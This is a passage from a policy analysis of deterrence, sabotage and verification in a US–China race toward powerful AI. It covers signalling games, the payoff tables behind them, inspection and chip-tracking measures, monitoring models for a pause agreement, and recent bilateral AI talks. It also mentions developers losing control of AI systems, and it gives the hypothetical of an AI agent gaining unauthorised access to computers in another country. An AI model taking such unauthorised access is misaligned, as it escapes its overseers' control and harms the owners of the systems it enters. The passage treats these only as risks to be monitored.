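### Whether a promise of restraint can prevent an attack

A state might also avoid sabotage by persuading its rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adapts signalling models from international relations to this problem. In its games, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The United States sends a costly signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains decisive power and chooses whether to use that power to threaten the rival's survival.

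In these games, a government cannot prove its good intentions by spending money. An aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an attack, since it expects to gain more from dominance later. It will therefore be willing to spend at least as much as a restrained government would, so the rival learns nothing from the spending.

A promise can work, but only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large a loss. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They admit that a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

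Governments also change. Even if the rival trusts the present leaders, it may fear that the next ones will be aggressive, or that power will make the present ones so. Using the symbols of the illustration, the rival refrains from attacking only if:

chance that a restrained government turns aggressive ≤ C ÷ L

With C = 10 and L = 100, that threshold is 10 per cent. The illustration's threshold is 20 per cent because half of its attacks fail, whereas an attack in Patell and Guest's games always ends the danger.

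The two thresholds can be combined. After an alarm, the watcher in the illustration thinks it 30 per cent likely that the project is real. Suppose it expects to suffer the loss L only if the developer's government is also aggressive. It will then attack only if it thinks aggression at least 67 per cent likely, since 30 per cent of 67 per cent is about 20 per cent. To avoid an attack, the developer's government would need only to persuade the watcher that the chance of restraint was better than one in three. Patell and Guest similarly conclude that partial reassurance may be enough when a rival has realistic doubts about what AI can do.

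This applies only to the deliberate use of AI. If the watcher mainly fears that the developer will lose control of its system, promises about how the government would use the system don't address that fear.

### Payoffs that nobody can measure

Some of these results need only weak assumptions about what each side stands to gain or lose, but others depend on quantities that no intelligence service could measure.

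| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| More false alarms give a developer less reason to hold back | Only that an attack hurts the developer |
| Perfect deterrence undoes itself | Only that attacks are costly and some alarms are false |
| Jelnov and colleagues' attack on a country with no bomb | How each side ranks the outcomes, and the cost of inspection |
| An alarm that is 30 per cent likely to be true leads to an attack | The watcher's losses, the cost of attacking and the success of sabotage |
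| The damage needed to deter a developer | The value of success to the developer |
| Tan's suicide region | The value of winning, the loser's share and the cost of a catastrophe |
| Patell and Guest's binding promise | The gain from dominance |

Analysts could roughly estimate how much money and time a developer would lose in an attack, because data centers have prices and construction times. Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran give some idea of how often sabotage works. Nobody has comparable evidence about the value of dominance through superintelligence or the harm it would do to a rival.

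James Fearon's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is directly relevant to that harm. Fearon, a political scientist whose work on the causes of war is influential, argues that AGI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. It would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads, and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. A country facing a nearly perfect missile defence could deliver its weapons in other ways, such as by smuggling them into enemy cities.

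North Korea illustrates Fearon's point. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon would expect China to remain similarly secure even if AGI made the United States vastly richer. He concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a pre-emptive attack.

In the illustration, Fearon's argument corresponds to a lower L. The next table keeps the other numbers the same, with a 5 per cent prior.

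| Loss if a dangerous project succeeds (L) | Certainty needed to attack | Attack after an alarm (30 per cent)? | Attack without an alarm (1.2 per cent)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33 per cent | No | No |
| 100 | 20 per cent | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1 per cent | Yes | Yes |

The quality of the monitoring affects the watcher's decision only in the middle row. A watcher that thinks it has relatively little to lose ignores its alarms, and one that thinks its survival is at stake attacks even when its monitoring has found nothing. Much more accurate monitoring could change the decision in the other two rows, but the hit rate and false-alarm rate in this example are already better than a real service could count on.

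Fearon's case for a low L is strong when the feared danger is invasion, but weaker for dangers that don't require defeating a country's armed forces. He expects AGI to make terrorism and political subversion easier, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that might themselves threaten security. A government that feared losing control of AI could accept his argument about submarines and still put L very high.

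The real value of L may also matter less than what leaders believe it to be. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on decision-makers' beliefs and expectations about AI. A government could attack because it wrongly believed that a rival's project threatened its survival, and accurate intelligence about the rival's present work would not correct that belief.

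## What agreed transparency would add

A government that feared being attacked by mistake could let its rival inspect its data centers. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of sabotage gives a state "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals". Abecassis objects that such a threat works only if the state can already see what it intends to punish, but this objection has several possible answers.

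### Whether threats can win inspections

Abecassis's own solution is to threaten assets with no clear link to a dangerous project, including targets outside AI. The attacker can find those without knowing whether a recursion has begun. But Abecassis thinks such coercion would be unprecedented, and notes that states have reason to resist blackmail. Anything a state disclosed under such pressure would also need close checking.

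A narrower threat might be more credible. A government could announce that it will treat any data center above 100 megawatts as suspect if the owner refuses inspectors. Satellites can find most data centers that large, and a refusal is obvious. But a company may refuse inspectors just to protect its trade secrets.

The penalty could also be milder than sabotage. Washington could make licences for advanced chips depend on inspections, for example, but China may not want the chips enough to accept them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

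Fear of a mistaken attack gives states a reason to accept inspection even when monitoring is poor. In the numerical illustration, a harmless developer was much safer when its rival's monitoring raised fewer false alarms. Such a developer gains more from admitting inspectors when its rival's intelligence is worse. This answers Abecassis only for harmless projects. A state with a dangerous project would refuse inspection or show inspectors only its other sites, much as Iraq did before 1991.

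States can also build transparency in steps. Satellites already show large construction sites clearly enough for a state to demand that its rivals declare them. A list of declared sites would then make further demands easier to enforce.

### What each measure could reveal

| Measure | Blind spot it would reduce | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and overflights | Undiscovered sites, unknown owners and users | Long used in arms control, never for AI |
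| Chip-location checks | Smuggled and missing chips | Optional software for some chips |
| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips in a building | Long used for nuclear weapons, never between rivals for AI |
| Records of computation | What the chips are doing | Small research tests |
| AI inspectors | Whether people still direct the research | Proposal |

Under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, members may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's whole territory at about three days' notice. The cameras can show details as small as 30 centimetres, and every member can obtain the pictures. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never joined. Commercial satellite pictures are now about as sharp, so overflights of data centers would add little detail. But aircraft could carry thermal sensors closer to the buildings, and the flights would give both governments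 the same pictures to refer to in a dispute.

Declarations would probably help more than overflights. If both states had to declare every large data center, any undeclared one would be a violation, and the state that found it would not have to prove that it was running a recursion.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 shows how an exemption can spoil such a rule. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to put new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in space, and Moscow claimed this was one until it admitted the violation in 1989. An AI agreement that exempted commercial data centers would invite states to claim that prohibited ones were commercial.

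The ABM Treaty also prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately concealing what those satellites were meant to check. An AI version could forbid developers to roof over cooling equipment or disguise power lines. This would cost companies little and keep present counting methods working.

Location checks would help to trace smuggled chips. A server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds:

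maximum distance = 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

Several servers together can narrow down a chip's location, usually to a country or region rather than a building. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that works this way. A smuggler would not install it, so a serious scheme would have to make the check compulsory and hard to remove. It would also need to cover Huawei's chips. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation, but Beijing is still unlikely to trust an American company to run the scheme.

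Inspectors inside a building could count the chips and read their serial numbers, which would replace estimates based on cooling fans. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the example of Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that relies heavily on such visits. The United States and China would declare their compute, inspectors would audit the data centers, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting each of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map once would take five and a half years, but developers would still have reason to comply if they didn't know which site was next.

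Counting chips would not show what they were computing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer keeps a record of each training run, and an inspector later repeats a small part of the run to see whether it produces the recorded fingerprint. The inspector needs to check only a sample of chips. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site had worked on an undeclared run and the inspector checked 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one of them would be:

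1 − 0.95^60 = 95 per cent

Researchers have tested related methods on small models, but no government has used them on a large cluster. The methods also work better for training than for a recursion, much of which would consist of finished models doing research. Records of inference could show how much compute a company reserved for its own agents, but not how closely people supervised those agents.

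An inspector would have to read plans, messages and code to judge supervision. METR did something like this at Anthropic, by invitation, and was still very unsure how much the company's progress had accelerated. A rival government's inspectors would get less help and less trust.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems that would examine such material on site and report only whether the developer was complying. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, whereas a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each contains 16 trillion bits. Britain and Norway built a similar prototype for nuclear inspections. It measured the radiation from a sealed container and showed a green or red light, without displaying the measurements, which could reveal a warhead's design.

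Verifying compliance with a ban on recursion would be harder for an AI inspector than detecting plutonium, because compliance has no physical signature. Both governments would have to trust the same software, and a developer might give it falsified records. A verdict of "not complying" would also be a poor basis for an attack, because outsiders could not examine the reasons for it.

### The secrets an inspection exposes

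The measures that reveal most about a recursion also reveal most about everything else a company does. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain this problem in *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control for technologies with both military and civilian uses. Inspectors have to see more to detect cheating when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and what they see exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Agreement is hardest when both are true, because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may expose more secrets than the host can accept.

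AI fits that description closely, because companies use the same chips for commercial work and research, and governments want the same models for military work. Anthropic's cuts to METR's public report show how much a developer may want to withhold.

MAIM gives governments another reason to refuse inspections. An inspector who learns how a data center gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. Because MAIM depends on data centers remaining vulnerable to sabotage, a government is unlikely to welcome inspectors who may be choosing targets. Chip-location checks reveal much less, so they are easier to accept but less useful for detecting an intelligence recursion.

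### How compute growth shortens an agreement

Monitoring that is good enough when an agreement begins may later become inadequate. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that agree to pause AI development for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up.

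Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later can close it faster. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months.

Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter cheating. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being stopped scores 3.2, and one that waits while its rival cheats scores 0.6. Monitoring discovers cheating at an average rate of m times a month. If the other country has w months in which to respond, the chance of discovery in time is:

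1 − e^(−m × w)

After a discovery the other country resumes development, so the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating then doesn't pay if:

m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383

Monitoring takes 27 × m points from each country, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

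| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Plan A's pause would last five years.

Abecassis's objection is weaker in this game, where monitoring that discovers only 32 per cent of cheating in time is enough to deter it, because a cheat risks losing the benefits of cooperation. The threat is also easy to carry out, since a country only has to resume its own work, not find and sabotage its rival's. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and a government that feared for its survival would hardly accept that risk.

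How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If a country needs two months to restart development, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. The same is true if compute doubles every three months instead of six, so an agreement that also slowed the growth of compute should last longer. Verified safety research by both countries extends the agreement to month 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable.

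A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. If China obtained far more chips, an agreement would therefore become harder to sustain, even if Chinese models were no closer to American ones.

Gan presents the payoffs as illustrative, and the game leaves out some things that matter for MAIM. It has no false alarms, so no country abandons the pause because of one. The monitoring cost includes the resources used but not the secrets exposed. The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the underlying simulation the leader can restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced stage first.

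The threat to resume racing may not be credible either. In the simulation, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather keep waiting than resume racing when a rival cheats. After 6.1 months, enough safety research has accumulated to make the threat credible, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. These dates are of little use for planning, but the mechanism is plausible. Inspectors who check only that capabilities have stopped advancing could miss how quickly a country was becoming able to break out of the agreement.

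### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have no known agreement to inspect AI data centers or declare their compute. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports.

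An incident channel between the US and China could stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the two might use it when, for example, an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on which incidents are serious enough to tell each other about. Even then, neither government could warn the other until the company had discovered the incident, and discovery was slow in the Hugging Face case.

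In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, also expects the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Shared methods could help each government interpret the other's test results but would not give it access to unreleased models.

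The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round would take place on 27 November. By early December there seemed to be no public confirmation that the meeting had happened.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no particular limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns the use of AI in war, so a company could start a recursion without breaking it.

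The two militaries have crisis channels of their own. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime safety group met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Officials could use these channels, which were not designed for AI, to explain a suspicious event or warn against retaliation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
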